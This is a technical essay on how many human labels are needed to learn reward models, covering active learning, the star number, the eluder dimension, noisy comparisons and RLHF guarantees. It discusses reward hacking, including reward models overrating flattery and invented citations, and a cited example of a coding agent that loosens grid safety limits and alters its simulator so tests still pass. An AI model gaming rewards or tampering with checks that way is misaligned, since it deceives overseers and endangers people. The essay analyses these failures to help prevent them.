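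Both problems have about 1,000 possible solutions when ε is 0.001, so the learner needs about 10 bits in each. In binary search, every label gives a full bit because both answers are equally likely. The first label on the circle gives only about 0.011 bits because the learner can almost always guess the answer. Each of the 1,000 hypotheses differs from the default on a small part of the circle, but together these parts cover the whole circle. This makes the disagreement coefficient θ about 1/ε, which cancels the saving.

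When exceptions are rare, most of the labels go to finding the first one. For a larger slice, Dasgupta's method labels random examples until it has at least one positive and one negative, then finds the two ends of the slice by binary search. If the slice holds 5% of the examples, the first stage takes about 20 labels and the second about 24. If it holds 0.1%, the first stage takes about 1,000 and the second still takes few. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), a paper on searching a language model's outputs for a correct answer, proves that any method that can learn a set of hypotheses from few labels can also find a single positive example with few labels, provided that "everything is negative" is one of the hypotheses. So if finding one exception takes many labels, learning where the exceptions lie must take many too.

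Labelling a different kind of example can sometimes restore the savings. Dasgupta adds a second, very rare group of examples, which every hypothesis splits into two equal halves. A binary search within that group shows roughly where the slice must be on the original circle, and the total falls back to about log(1/ε) labels. The learner must first find those rare examples, which means looking through about 1/τ unlabelled examples if they make up a share τ of the pool. The most informative comparison may therefore involve answers that no user would ever see.

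### The star number

A default hypothesis drawn as a point with a line to each of its exceptions looks like a star. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) turns this into a general measure of difficulty, the star number s. A set of examples forms a star if some default hypothesis has, for each example in the set, a rival that differs from it on that example and on no other in the set. The star number is the size of the largest such set.

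For a cut-off, s is 2. If one example is just below the cut-off and another is just above it, moving the cut-off slightly can change either label alone. To change the label of a third example further out, the cut-off would have to pass one of the nearer examples and change its label too. For intervals, s is infinite. If the default interval contains none of the examples, switching to a tiny interval around any one example changes only that example's label, however many examples there are.

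| Hypotheses | Star number |
|---|---|
| A cut-off on a line | 2 |
| A cut-off on one of d features, when the learner does not know which | 2d |
| Intervals of width at least w, on a line of length 1 | about 2/w |
| Intervals of any width | infinite |
| Straight-line boundaries in two or more dimensions | infinite |

The second row comes from *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) and the others from Hanneke and Yang. Hanneke and Yang proved that, without noise and under the least favorable distribution of examples, the number of labels needed is at least about the smaller of the star number s and 1/ε, and at most about s × log(1/ε). The saving is therefore exponential when s is finite, but when s is infinite the number of labels grows as 1/ε, as in passive learning. They also showed that the star number equals the largest value the disagreement coefficient takes under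 any distribution.

A finite star number can still be large. For intervals at least 1% wide, it is about 200. At ε = 0.001, active learning then needs roughly 200 labels or more, while passive learning needs about 1,000. At ε = 0.000001, ignoring constants, active learning needs at most about 2,800 labels, compared with about a million for passive learning. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy use "exponential savings" to mean only the dependence on ε, so a method can have exponential savings and still need more labels than a developer can afford.

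A neural network can represent straight-line boundaries, so a neural-network reward model also has an infinite star number. Exponential savings therefore can't be guaranteed in every case. Savings can still be large in a particular case, because the bound describes the worst target and distribution. Even intervals, for example, are easy to learn when they are wide.

The same obstacle appears when a language model generates candidate answers and each is expensive to check. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* proves that in the worst case the cost of the search exceeds its benchmark by a factor that grows with a version of the star number. The factor stops growing when it reaches the ratio of the cost of a check to the cost of a reward score.

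### Noisy labels

Human preferences are noisier than these examples. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a single person's label will disagree with the majority 40% of the time.

Noise of this kind is manageable as long as it stays clearly below 50%. Suppose each label is wrong with probability at most β, and some hypothesis matches the majority on every pair. Hanneke and Yang's bounds stay logarithmic for classes with a finite star number, but grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2β)². That factor is 4 when β is 25%, 25 when β is 40%, and 2,500 when β is 49%. In the search for the best length, this means asking several people at every step and going with the majority.

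Near the cut-off, however, the noise does not stay below any fixed level. An answer of almost exactly w words is about as good with another 100 words as without them, so people split nearly evenly. Matti Kääriäinen showed in 2006 how many labels this can require, in an argument that Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy retell. In the argument, there is only one pair to judge, and people prefer the first answer with a probability of either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. The learner cannot choose what to label, so it can only collect labels until the majority is clear, which takes about 1/ε² of them. For ε = 0.001, it takes about 680,000 labels for the majority of a sample to have a 95% chance of being right.

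Real data would mix such near-ties with easier pairs. Suppose agreement falls steadily to 50% as the length approaches w, so that halving the distance from an even split also halves the number of pairs that close to it. This is a special case of a noise condition named after the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov. Up to logarithmic factors, Hanneke and Yang's bounds then give

passive learning: about 1/ε^1.5 labels

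active learning: about 1/ε labels

For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, it takes 32,000 labels without choosing and 1,000 with it. Choosing still saves a great deal, but the saving is no longer exponential, and the lower bound shows that no method can make it so. The star number also no longer matters much at this level of noise. All classes with the same VC dimension need about the same number of labels, because near-ties now require at least as many labels as the search for exceptions. Guarantees for preference learning often assume there are no near-ties. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) bounds the number of queries by about d²/Δ², where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest amount by which any inferior answer falls short of the best.

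Perfectly consistent labels can also look noisy if none of the hypotheses is right. For example, a classifier might see only the lengths of two answers and have to choose between "longer is better" and "shorter is better". If people judge the content, and the longer answer wins in 50.1% of pairs, the labels look almost random given only the lengths. Finding the slightly better rule again takes about 1/ε² labels. Kääriäinen proved that this lower bound holds with only two hypotheses, even if every person would give the same label.

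In general, let ν be the error rate of the best hypothesis, counting both noisy labels and preferences it cannot represent. When ν is much larger than ε, the main term for passive learning is about dν/ε², and active learning cannot do better than about dν²/ε², which is smaller by a factor of 1/ν. Hanneke and Yang reached the lower figure only when some hypothesis matched the majority on every pair. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed that condition and proved that every set of hypotheses benefits, whatever its star number. If the best possible reward model disagrees with 1% of labels, choosing which pairs to label reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about 100. If it disagrees with 30%, which is plausible for close human judgements, the guaranteed factor is only about three.

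### What abstention recovers

Kääriäinen concluded that active learning needed a different goal, since exponential savings were not to be expected under realistic conditions. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy propose a goal that lets the classifier decline to answer. Each abstention counts as slightly less than the half an error that a random guess makes on average, for example 0.49 of an error.

In the problem with a single pair and ε = 0.001, the better hypothesis has an error rate of 0.499. A classifier that abstains pays 0.49, so it beats the better hypothesis without requesting a single label. For any distribution, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy proved that the number of labels needed is at most about

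θ × d × log²(1/ε) / p²

Here p is the discount for abstaining, 0.01 in the example, and the formula leaves out some smaller terms inside the logarithm. When θ is bounded, as it is for a cut-off, the label count again depends logarithmically on ε, even if none of the hypotheses is right. But the discount has a large effect on the count, because 1/p² is 10,000 when an abstention counts as 0.49 of an error and 100 when it counts as 0.4.

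Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, shows that the exponential saving depends on comparing a classifier that may abstain with a hypothesis that must always answer. To match the best abstaining classifier, the classifier would have to determine whether a pair was just clear enough to be worth answering, which takes about 1/ε² labels, as before.

Abstention also keeps a learner from wasting labels on near-ties. A learner that requests labels wherever it is unsure may use all of them on pairs of equally good answers, because it stays unsure about those pairs indefinitely, even though the outcome hardly matters. Zhu constructs problems in which any learner of this type still has an error of about 1/B after B labels. On the same problems, the algorithm in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) reaches any error ε with a number of labels that grows only as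 a power of log(1/ε). It fits scores by ordinary regression, which makes it practical to run, and abstains only on pairs that are close to an even split. Zhu also gives a bound that does not depend on ε, which holds when the noise stays below a fixed level and the set of scoring functions is finite. This bound is proportional to the eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner can keep meeting examples whose scores are not determined by earlier ones.

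For a reward model, abstaining could mean passing the pair to a person or treating the two answers as tied. This helps with near-ties but not with the slices on Dasgupta's circle. The formula still includes θ. In a slice nobody has labelled, people might agree completely while the reward model is confidently wrong.

### Length biases and loopholes

A bias towards length resembles the cut-off problem, because correcting it mostly requires finding the length at which people stop wanting more. The developer can easily request a 1,500-word answer instead of waiting for the policy to produce one by chance. If 75% of people share the majority's view at every length, asking 25 people at each of the 17 steps needed for 10 nats takes 425 labels, and the whole search succeeds about 94% of the time. Real agreement would be weaker in the last few steps, but an error there does little harm because the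 two answers are almost equally good.

The search takes more labels if the developer does not know that length is the problem. If the cut-off could be on any one of 500 measurable features, such as the number of headings or exclamation marks, the star number is 1,000. The number of labels needed then grows in proportion to the number of features, but still only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

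Unrelated loopholes resemble the circle. A reward model might be accurate except that it overrates answers that invent citations, flatter the reader, or use some odd format nobody has thought of. If a label on flattery gives no information about invented citations, every loophole is a separate slice. Suppose the reward model is badly wrong about one of 22,000 equally rare styles, which 10 nats of optimization are enough to reach. A developer who searches for that style in the starting policy's answers has to test about 11,000 styles for an even chance of finding it, even if earlier labels guide the choice of later ones. The number of labels therefore grows as e^K for both active and passive learning.

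On-policy labels would reveal this style once the optimizer had found it. But the reward model may also overrate other styles that remain untested, and correcting the first exploit protects against those only if the correction generalizes to them.

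## When does a label on one exploit rule out others?

Suppose labellers notice that a reward model overrates invented citations, and the developers correct it. If the reward model also overrates flattery, the optimizer can exploit that instead. The correction for invented citations might also lower the scores of flattering answers, depending on what the two kinds of answer have in common. Fixing a million styles of answer could take 20 corrections in a favorable case and a million in the worst case.

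A correction can take one label or many, depending on how precisely it has to fix a score. A correction is simplest to analyze when it reveals an answer's exact gold reward.

### Exploits that share features

Suppose the gold reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the answer:

r(y) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The features x are things a program can measure, such as the length of an answer or the number of compliments to the reader. The learner has to find the weights w.

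With just these two features, the reward model gives 0.4 points per 100 words and 0.5 points per compliment, but the true weights are 0.1 and −0.2. The optimizer first finds long answers. One with 1,500 words and no compliments scores 6 points but is worth only 1.5. When a human label corrects that score, the weight for length must become 0.1, because the answer has no compliments. The new weight also corrects the scores of 3,000-word answers, which nobody has labelled.

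The optimizer then exploits compliments. An answer with 500 words and four compliments scores 2.5 points but is worth −0.3, so each compliment must be worth −0.2. Both weights are now right, so every combination of length and compliments gets the right score and a third exploit is impossible.

With d features, there can be at most d surprises. If a new answer's features are a weighted sum of the features of earlier answers, its reward is the same weighted sum of their rewards, so the learner can already calculate it. A surprising answer's features must therefore be linearly independent of those of all earlier answers, and a d-dimensional space can contain at most d linearly independent vectors.

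### The eluder dimension

Real corrections are approximate, and real rewards may not be linear. The eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013, extends the count to these cases. It is the length of the longest sequence of answers in which a learner who has seen the gold rewards of all the earlier answers could still be substantially wrong about the next one. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) describes it as a counterpart of vector-space dimension that allows for nonlinear and approximate dependence.

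Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use the following definition. Let f* be the true reward function and ε a tolerance. Find the longest list of answers x₁, x₂, … and possible reward functions f₁, f₂, … such that for every i

|fᵢ(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)| > ε

The eluder dimension is the length of the longest list of answers x₁, x₂, … that meets the following condition at tolerance ε or any larger one. For each answer xᵢ, the learner considers some candidate fᵢ whose error on xᵢ is greater than the tolerance, while its squared errors on the earlier answers x₁ to xᵢ₋₁ add up to at most the tolerance squared. This means fᵢ fits all the corrections so far but is clearly wrong about the next answer.

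This limits the number of rounds in a loop of corrections. Suppose that in each round, the developers refit the reward model closely to all past corrections, and the optimizer then finds an answer whose score is off by more than ε. Each round adds one entry to the kind of list in the definition, so the loop must end once the list reaches its maximum length. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) uses the same argument to limit the number of rounds in an algorithm that asks an expert for help.

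With a tolerance, a single feature can cause several surprises. An error in the weight for length that is too small to notice at 100 extra words is 16 times as large at 1,600. By the definition, the squared length of each surprising answer must exceed the sum of the squared lengths of the earlier ones. That sum therefore at least doubles with each surprise, so at most nine surprises can occur between 100 and 1,600 extra words.

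For d features, the limit is about

1 + d × log(1 + γ/ε²)

up to a constant factor, according to *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (2022). Here γ depends on how large the weights and features can be. With d = 20, γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 93 corrections. A tolerance ten times finer only doubles this to about 185.

A comparison gives much less information than an exact score. If two answers are about equally good, it takes around 400 labels to estimate the difference between their scores with a standard error of 0.1 points. At that rate, 93 corrections take about 37,000 labels, slightly fewer than the 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference. A blatant exploit needs only a few labels, because we only need to learn that people dislike it. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) uses a generalized eluder dimension for learning from preferences.

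### The order of corrections

The eluder dimension assumes that the answers arrive in the least helpful order, which matters for cut-offs. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus to every answer above some length, but people don't value length. A correction at 401 words rules out every cut-off up to 401, but a bonus that starts at 402 words still fits. If the policy lengthens its answers by one word at a time, the reward model can be wrong again at every length. Li and colleagues give the eluder dimension of a cut-off with n possible positions as n, although its star number is only 2.

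A developer who chooses what to label can do far better. Every cut-off in this example gives a bonus to the longest possible answer, so one corrective label on that answer rules them all out. On-policy labels may arrive in an order closer to the unhelpful one, because the policy moves in small steps and labels cover only answers the policy has reached. This suggests that when labellers find an exploit, developers should also ask for labels on exaggerated versions of it that the policy has not yet produced.

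### Exploits with nothing in common

If each exploit is a lone exception, like the slices on Dasgupta's circle, no labeling order helps. Correcting one of N such styles leaves the other N − 1 as uncertain as before. The eluder dimension is N, the largest it can be with N possible answers. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts lone exceptions with cut-offs because both have a large eluder dimension, but only lone exceptions also have a large star number.

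The same set of answers can belong to either case. Twenty features that an answer either has or lacks, such as headings, compliments or citations, combine into about a million styles. The number of corrections needed depends on how people's judgement of one feature varies with the others.

| What the gold reward depends on | Unknown weights |
|---|---|
| Each feature separately | 20 |
| Features and pairs of features | 210 |
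| Features, pairs and triples | 1,350 |
| Every combination in its own way | 1,048,575 |

If corrections are exact, the number needed equals the number of weights. Pairs matter if, for example, a compliment is pleasant in a short reply but irritating in a long one. Even with only one label per style, all of HelpSteer3-Preference could cover only about 4% of the styles in the last row. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) gives the example of a standard algorithm for choosing among unrelated actions, which begins by trying every action once.

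Neural networks can behave like either end of the table. Li and colleagues proved that the eluder dimension can grow exponentially with d if a ReLU, a standard building block that turns negative values into zero, follows the weighted sum. Such a function can give a bonus to answers close to one combination of features and nothing to all others, and the number of combinations that are far enough apart grows exponentially with d. So the eluder dimension gives no useful limit on the number of corrections for a large network. This is a worst case, and Li and colleagues mention several works in which the guarantee from the eluder dimension was much looser than necessary.

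Developers could avoid the worst case by retraining only the reward model's last layer, which computes a weighted sum of features from the rest of the network. The number of corrections needed would then depend on the number of features. But this works only if the features can express what people want. If they do not distinguish an invented citation from a real one, lowering the score of the invented one also lowers the score of the real one.

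### How many bits a safe reward must carry

An AI agent that acts over many steps can produce far more distinct outcomes than there are styles of answer. Marklund and colleagues consider a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer can patch this loophole once someone notices it, but they argue that there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

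Their theorem puts a number on this. A designer fixes a proxy reward for outcomes before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. If the average gold reward is to reach a safety threshold V, the proxy reward must carry at least this many bits of information about the gold reward:

bits ≥ (1/a) × kl(V, b)

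kl(V, b) = V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))

The second factor is the KL divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability b. The baseline b is roughly the gold reward that an equally capable agent would earn by optimizing a reward function unrelated to what people want, plus a margin for variation. V lies between b and the value of the world without the agent's help.

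The other quantity, a, is attainability. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The theorem uses the largest value over all outcomes. For the grid agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. The agent influences part of this record but does not control the weather or the customers' requests, so even the most attainable record is very unlikely.

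If V = 0.5, b = 0.01 and a = 1/1,000,000, the second factor is 2.33 bits, and the proxy reward must carry at least 2.33 million bits.

The theorem assumes that the gold rewards of different outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that what the agent can attain carries no information about what people want.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, later called the idea behind this baseline problematic because the baseline depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They replaced it with the value of a course of events that is independent of human preferences and has the simplest possible description. One example is filling the world of the computer game Minecraft with random blocks, which almost certainly won't produce the kind of city a player wants. If rewards are independent across outcomes, both definitions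 give the average gold reward of an arbitrary outcome, so the calculation above stays the same.

### Why the bits multiply

Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case first. Every outcome is either safe, with a gold reward of 1, or unsafe, with a gold reward of 0. Each outcome is safe with probability 0.01, independently of the others, and attainable with probability one in a million.

Suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, then one group is drawn and only its outcomes are attainable. The designer has to specify the proxy reward before the draw. After the draw, the agent chooses the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward.

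If the proxy reward carries no information about a group, the top outcome in that group is safe 1% of the time. Identifying an outcome that is certain to be safe takes about log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, while being right half the time takes at least 2.33 bits. Because the groups have nothing in common, information about one does not help with any other, so being right half the time across a million groups takes at least 2.33 million bits.

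The designer cannot save bits by concentrating on some groups. Getting half the groups right with certainty and ignoring the rest would also make the agent's choice safe about half the time, but it would take an average of 3.3 bits per group. The KL divergence is convex, so spreading the effort evenly takes the fewest bits.

The inequality also holds for a chatbot, a case the paper does not work out. Let an outcome be a prompt together with its answer. The policy can write any answer but does not choose the prompt. If users send a million different prompts equally often, a is one in a million, and the bound requires 2.33 bits for each prompt. For a single prompt, a is 1 and the bound is 2.33 bits in total. Falling below the threshold here leads to poor answers rather than a catastrophe.

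### From bits to labels

A label carries at most one bit, so a designer with no other information about the gold reward needs at least 2.33 million labels, nearly 60 times the number of comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference. If labels are wrong 25% of the time, each carries at most 0.19 bits, and the minimum rises to about 12 million.

Active learning does not lower this minimum, because even a well-chosen label provides at most one bit. But labels are rarely the only source of information. A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a great deal of text about what people like, and designers can also write instructions or code. All of this counts towards the 2.33 million bits.

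A minimum of a few million labels is expensive but perhaps not out of reach. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if attainability is much lower or safe outcomes are much rarer. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues guess, without measurements, that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the designer would need a contingency plan with millions or billions of such outcomes.

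The theorem does not mention the length of a task, but one can infer an exponential dependence by adding an assumption. Suppose that each step of a task includes an event with two equally likely results that the agent cannot influence. A complete record of T steps then has an attainability of at most 1/2^T. If every difference between records also gives an unrelated gold reward, the minimum number of bits doubles with every step:

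| Steps | Minimum bits, with V = 0.5 and b = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2,400 |
| 20 | 2.4 million |
| 30 | 2.5 billion |

Both parts of the assumption are necessary, because a long task has high attainability if the agent controls everything in it and needs far fewer bits if most events in it do not matter.

### Outcomes that share a reward

Marklund and colleagues begin to address such cases by dividing the outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same gold reward, and different cells are independent. A label on one outcome therefore reveals the gold reward of every outcome in its cell but gives no information about other cells. The same inequality holds, but a is now the probability of reaching any outcome in the cell rather than one particular outcome.

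Suppose only 10 of the 20 events in a task affect what people want. Records that differ only in the other 10 events then belong to the same cell. The agent can reach a given cell with probability at most 1/2^10, and the minimum falls from 2.4 million bits to about 2,400.

Marklund and colleagues nevertheless expect generalization to help little. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that an agent able to reach one outcome in a cell can reach all the similar outcomes in it. A cell is then no more attainable than a single outcome, so the number of bits does not fall. The second assumption fails in the example of the 20 events, because only one pattern of the irrelevant events will occur and the agent can therefore reach some records in a cell but not others. Sharing rewards within a cell saves bits whenever the differences inside it are both outside the agent's control and unimportant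 to people.

A label also applies to everything in its cell and nothing outside it. The million styles built from 20 features do not divide into a few independent cells, because almost every style has its own reward. Yet 20 corrections are enough if a style's reward is the sum of its features' weights. The theorem does not cover this kind of sharing, and Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization to future work.

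### Does independence hold?

Independence is plainly false for ordinary answers, since the reward models of Aouad and colleagues improved answers to prompts that nobody had labelled. That success doesn't settle whether independence is also false for the outcomes that a strong optimizer finds. It may be closer to the truth there, because the optimizer searches for places where the reward model generalizes badly.

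Independence also excludes simple rules that use the present state of the world. In their follow-up paper, Marklund and colleagues point out that this state carries information about what people want, because people keep shaping the world to suit them and also evolved to live in it, for example by breathing the oxygen in the air. Researchers studying side effects use this information when they penalize an agent for unnecessary changes to its environment.

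Such a penalty takes few bits to state and might prevent many different catastrophes. If rewards were independent, the penalty would be worthless, because an outcome close to the present would be no better on average than any other. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the penalty must fail. A capable agent might still get around it, for example by changing the sensors that measure the agent's effects.

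### Correcting the reward while the agent acts

The theorem applies only to a reward the designer fixes in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could do better by learning human preferences as it goes. The designer can react to what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and infer human preferences from the environment. They call for research into when such updating prevents a catastrophe.

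In their simple case, once the designer knows which of the million groups is attainable, only that group matters, and the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits. On-policy labels can bring a similar reduction for the same reason.

The saving depends on the labels arriving after the agent has learned what it can attain but before it does something irreversible. If the environment changes and another group becomes attainable, the designer must supply information about that group too. For the chatbot with a million unrelated prompts, the designer would have to judge answers to each new prompt as it arrives, which would leave little reason to have a reward model.

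### Rare states in large task spaces

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion using a different framework, in which people and AI systems exchange messages until their expectations about a set of objectives nearly agree. Each task has D possible states, and the agents' prior beliefs differ by an amount ν. Agents with limited computing power estimate each other's expectations by drawing samples.

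Nayebi proves that in some cases where the agents disagree about something very rare, they must draw at least about 1/ν samples before they exchange the first message. If ν is about e^−D, where D is the number of states, the number of samples is exponential in D. With D = 20, the agents need at least about 485 million samples.

The exponential growth comes from how rare the needle is. In a task with 20 equally likely states, a few dozen samples would show most of them. A large task space allows extremely rare states, but its size alone does not make the number of samples grow exponentially. The theorem also applies to one family of communication protocols, and it is about the number of samples rather than the number of labels.

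Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large task spaces with finite samples. The needle example supports a weaker claim, that no fixed number of samples can cover every possible task of this kind. It does not show that an optimizer will reach the states the samples missed, or that a correction on other states cannot also cover them.

Nayebi's practical advice, which does not depend on the stronger claim, is to test the parts of the task space that matter most for safety, for example by deliberately searching for failures, instead of trying to cover everything evenly. This works best for dangers that someone can name in advance, such as false medical advice. Nayebi also proves that the communication needed can grow in proportion to the number of objectives, and therefore advises developers to combine or prioritize them. Replacing a million unrelated requirements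 with 20 shared features would be an extreme case of combining objectives.

### Testing whether a correction carries over

Developers can test whether known exploits share structure by correcting the reward model on half of them and checking whether its scores for the other half also become more accurate. If correcting it on padding and flattery also makes it score invented citations more accurately, the exploits have something in common that the reward model can use.

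*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) provides a theory for tests of this kind. It describes the designer's intention as a large collection of requirements, each with its own examples and measure of loss, and a maximum acceptable loss. A system trains on some requirements, and the designer then tests it on new ones drawn at random from the same collection. Once the loss on a requirement is below its maximum, further reductions don't count, so success on easy requirements cannot make up for failure on hard ones.

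They measure failure by the average squared amount by which the loss exceeds its maximum. To estimate how much worse this is on new requirements than on those used for training, within ε and with probability 1 − δ, their simplest method needs

8 × log(4/δ) / ε² new requirements

and about 1/ε examples for each. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples, half of them for the training requirements. These numbers do not depend on the size of the network. A second method needs fewer examples when ε is small.

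A good average does not guarantee that every exploit is gone. Suppose one requirement in 22,000 covers an exploit that 10 nats of optimization can reach. There is an 85% chance that none of the 3,506 new requirements tests for it, and even if one does, it barely changes the average. The new requirements must also come from the same collection as the exploits the optimizer will find, but a list that people wrote may leave out whatever nobody has thought of. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that faithfully represent what people want, and when training on some requirements leads to success on others.

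## What do the guarantees for learning rewards from comparisons promise?

The eluder dimension counts corrections that reveal exact gold rewards. Other theorems bound how much gold reward a policy can lose after a given number of comparisons, assuming that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

Most of these guarantees also assume that the gold reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features. A neural reward model fits this assumption only if its developers retrain just the last layer and the fixed features can express what people want. Ordinary training changes the features too, so these guarantees do not apply to it.

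### An accurate fit can still give a bad policy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model works, in a limited sense. Call the difference between two answers' scores the lead. After n comparisons, the typical error of the predicted leads on the labelled pairs is, with high probability, at most about

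(1/γ) × √(d/n)

With 100 features and 40,000 labels, √(d/n) is 0.05 points. The constant γ depends on how large scores can get.

This error is an average over the labelled pairs, so it can be small even if the reward model is badly wrong about an answer that few pairs contain. Suppose labellers compare answers A and B 9,999 times but compare answer C with A only once. C is one point worse than A, so the single label has a 27% chance of favoring C. If it does, the best fit gives C as high a score as possible, because C appears in no other comparison. A policy that picks the highest-scoring answer then picks C and loses a point. The mistake barely changes an average over 10,000 pairs, and ten times as many comparisons between A and B would not correct it.

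Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the highest-scoring answer is, on average, at least 0.1 points worse than the best one, however many labels there are. The policy in this theorem optimizes without limit, like best-of-N with a very large N. A small KL budget would limit the damage if the starting policy rarely gave answer C.

### Acting on a pessimistic estimate

Zhu and colleagues repair the policy without collecting any new labels. They keep every set of weights that is close enough to the best fit to be plausible. They then judge each policy by the lowest reward that any of these weights would give it, and choose the policy for which this lowest reward is highest. For a single answer this amounts to

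pessimistic score = fitted score − margin × uncertainty

The margin shrinks as labels accumulate. The uncertainty is large if the answer's features differ from those of a reference answer in ways that are rare among the labelled pairs. If A is the reference, its pessimistic score is zero. C has a high score but only one label, so the subtraction takes its score far below zero and the policy keeps A.

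The loss of the pessimistic policy is at most about

(Λ/γ) × √(d/n)

where Λ measures how poorly the labelled pairs cover the best policy's answers. The labels do not have to cover the exploits, because pessimism already keeps the policy away from answers that nobody has labelled. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, apart from γ, no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

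The number of labels needed can still grow exponentially with the KL budget K, because Λ can. Suppose every answer has its own feature, and the best answer makes up e^−K of the starting policy's answers. About the same share of random comparisons will include that answer, so Λ is about e^(K/2), and keeping the loss constant takes a number of labels proportional to e^K. Without those labels, the pessimistic policy chooses a worse answer that the labels do cover. Pessimism therefore prevents overoptimization but does not extend the range over which optimization helps.

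The exact procedure requires linear rewards. For neural reward models, Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations from offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on fixed datasets. They also see their theorem as justifying the usual KL penalty. That penalty is a crude substitute because it discourages departures from the starting policy equally, whether or not labels support them.

### Choosing prompts to improve coverage

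A developer who can still choose what to label may be able to improve the coverage. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, give an example in which labeling randomly chosen prompts is not enough. It has N prompts with two possible answers each, and the gold reward depends on two features, which we can call detail and caution. The better answer is more detailed and equally cautious on every prompt but one, where it is less detailed but much more cautious.

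If a developer labels far fewer than N random prompts, the odd prompt will probably not be among them. The labels then show only that people like detail, so the fit puts all its weight on detail and none on caution. The policy then picks the wrong answer on the odd prompt. With 100,000 prompts and 1,000 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time, and the policy loses 11.5 points on that prompt.

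Das and colleagues describe this as a constant loss, but they measure loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 100,000 prompts, the loss is about 0.0001 points. The example also depends on having far fewer labels than prompts, so it does not show that random labelling would still fail with enough labels. The example does give developers a reason to worry about rare prompts where a single failure is serious.

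Their algorithm computes the uncertainty of the predicted lead for every prompt and pair of answers, then requests a label where that uncertainty is largest. In the example, it reaches the odd prompt by its second label, because the features alone show that comparisons of detail provide no information about caution. If every loophole had its own feature, as in Dasgupta's circle, the algorithm would have to try them one by one.

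After T labels, the loss on the worst prompt is at most about d × √(κ/T), leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the weights. Reducing it to ε therefore takes about

κ × d²/ε² labels

where κ grows exponentially with the largest possible lead and is about 150 for five points. With 20 features and a target of half a point, that is about 240,000 labels. The policy no longer needs pessimism, because the algorithm has left no prompt with a large uncertainty.

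That guarantee requires searching through every possible answer, which is impossible for a language model. The practical version by Das and colleagues chooses among pairs generated beforehand, so it may miss answers that the optimizer finds later. They extend the theory to nonlinear rewards, but only for classes of reward functions with limited complexity, which may not include large networks.

### Asking only when unsure

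Ji and colleagues consider a system that must answer prompts as they arrive. Its regret is the total gold reward it loses by not always giving the best answer. For each prompt, the system draws one answer at random and looks for the answer with the largest plausible lead over it. It requests a label only if the uncertainty of that lead is at or above a threshold.

They bound the number of queries at about d²/Δ² and the regret at about d²/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best answer and any inferior one. Neither bound grows with the number of prompts, so the system eventually stops making queries and stops making mistakes.

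Each query reduces the uncertainty about some combination of features, so with d features the uncertainty can exceed a threshold Γ only about d/Γ² times. Ji and colleagues set Γ to about Δ/√d, which makes the error in any predicted lead smaller than Δ. Every other answer is at least Δ worse than the best one, so the answer that looks best must be the best. Substituting this threshold into d/Γ² gives the d²/Δ² queries.

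For d = 20 and Δ = 0.1, the formula gives 40,000 queries, but it leaves out a factor for the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. If leads can reach two points, the largest the proof allows, this factor is about 90 and the total rises to 3.6 million.

The gap is a strong assumption for free text, because changing one word can make an answer only very slightly worse. Δ may therefore be close to zero, which makes the bound useless. The system also needs the value of Δ in advance, although Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values.

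Their practical version for neural networks treats a small predicted lead as a sign of uncertainty, and they acknowledge that their theory does not cover it. The change matters for exploits because a reward model that badly overrates padding predicts a large lead for the padded answer, so under this rule nobody would be asked to check it.

### The price of lower regret

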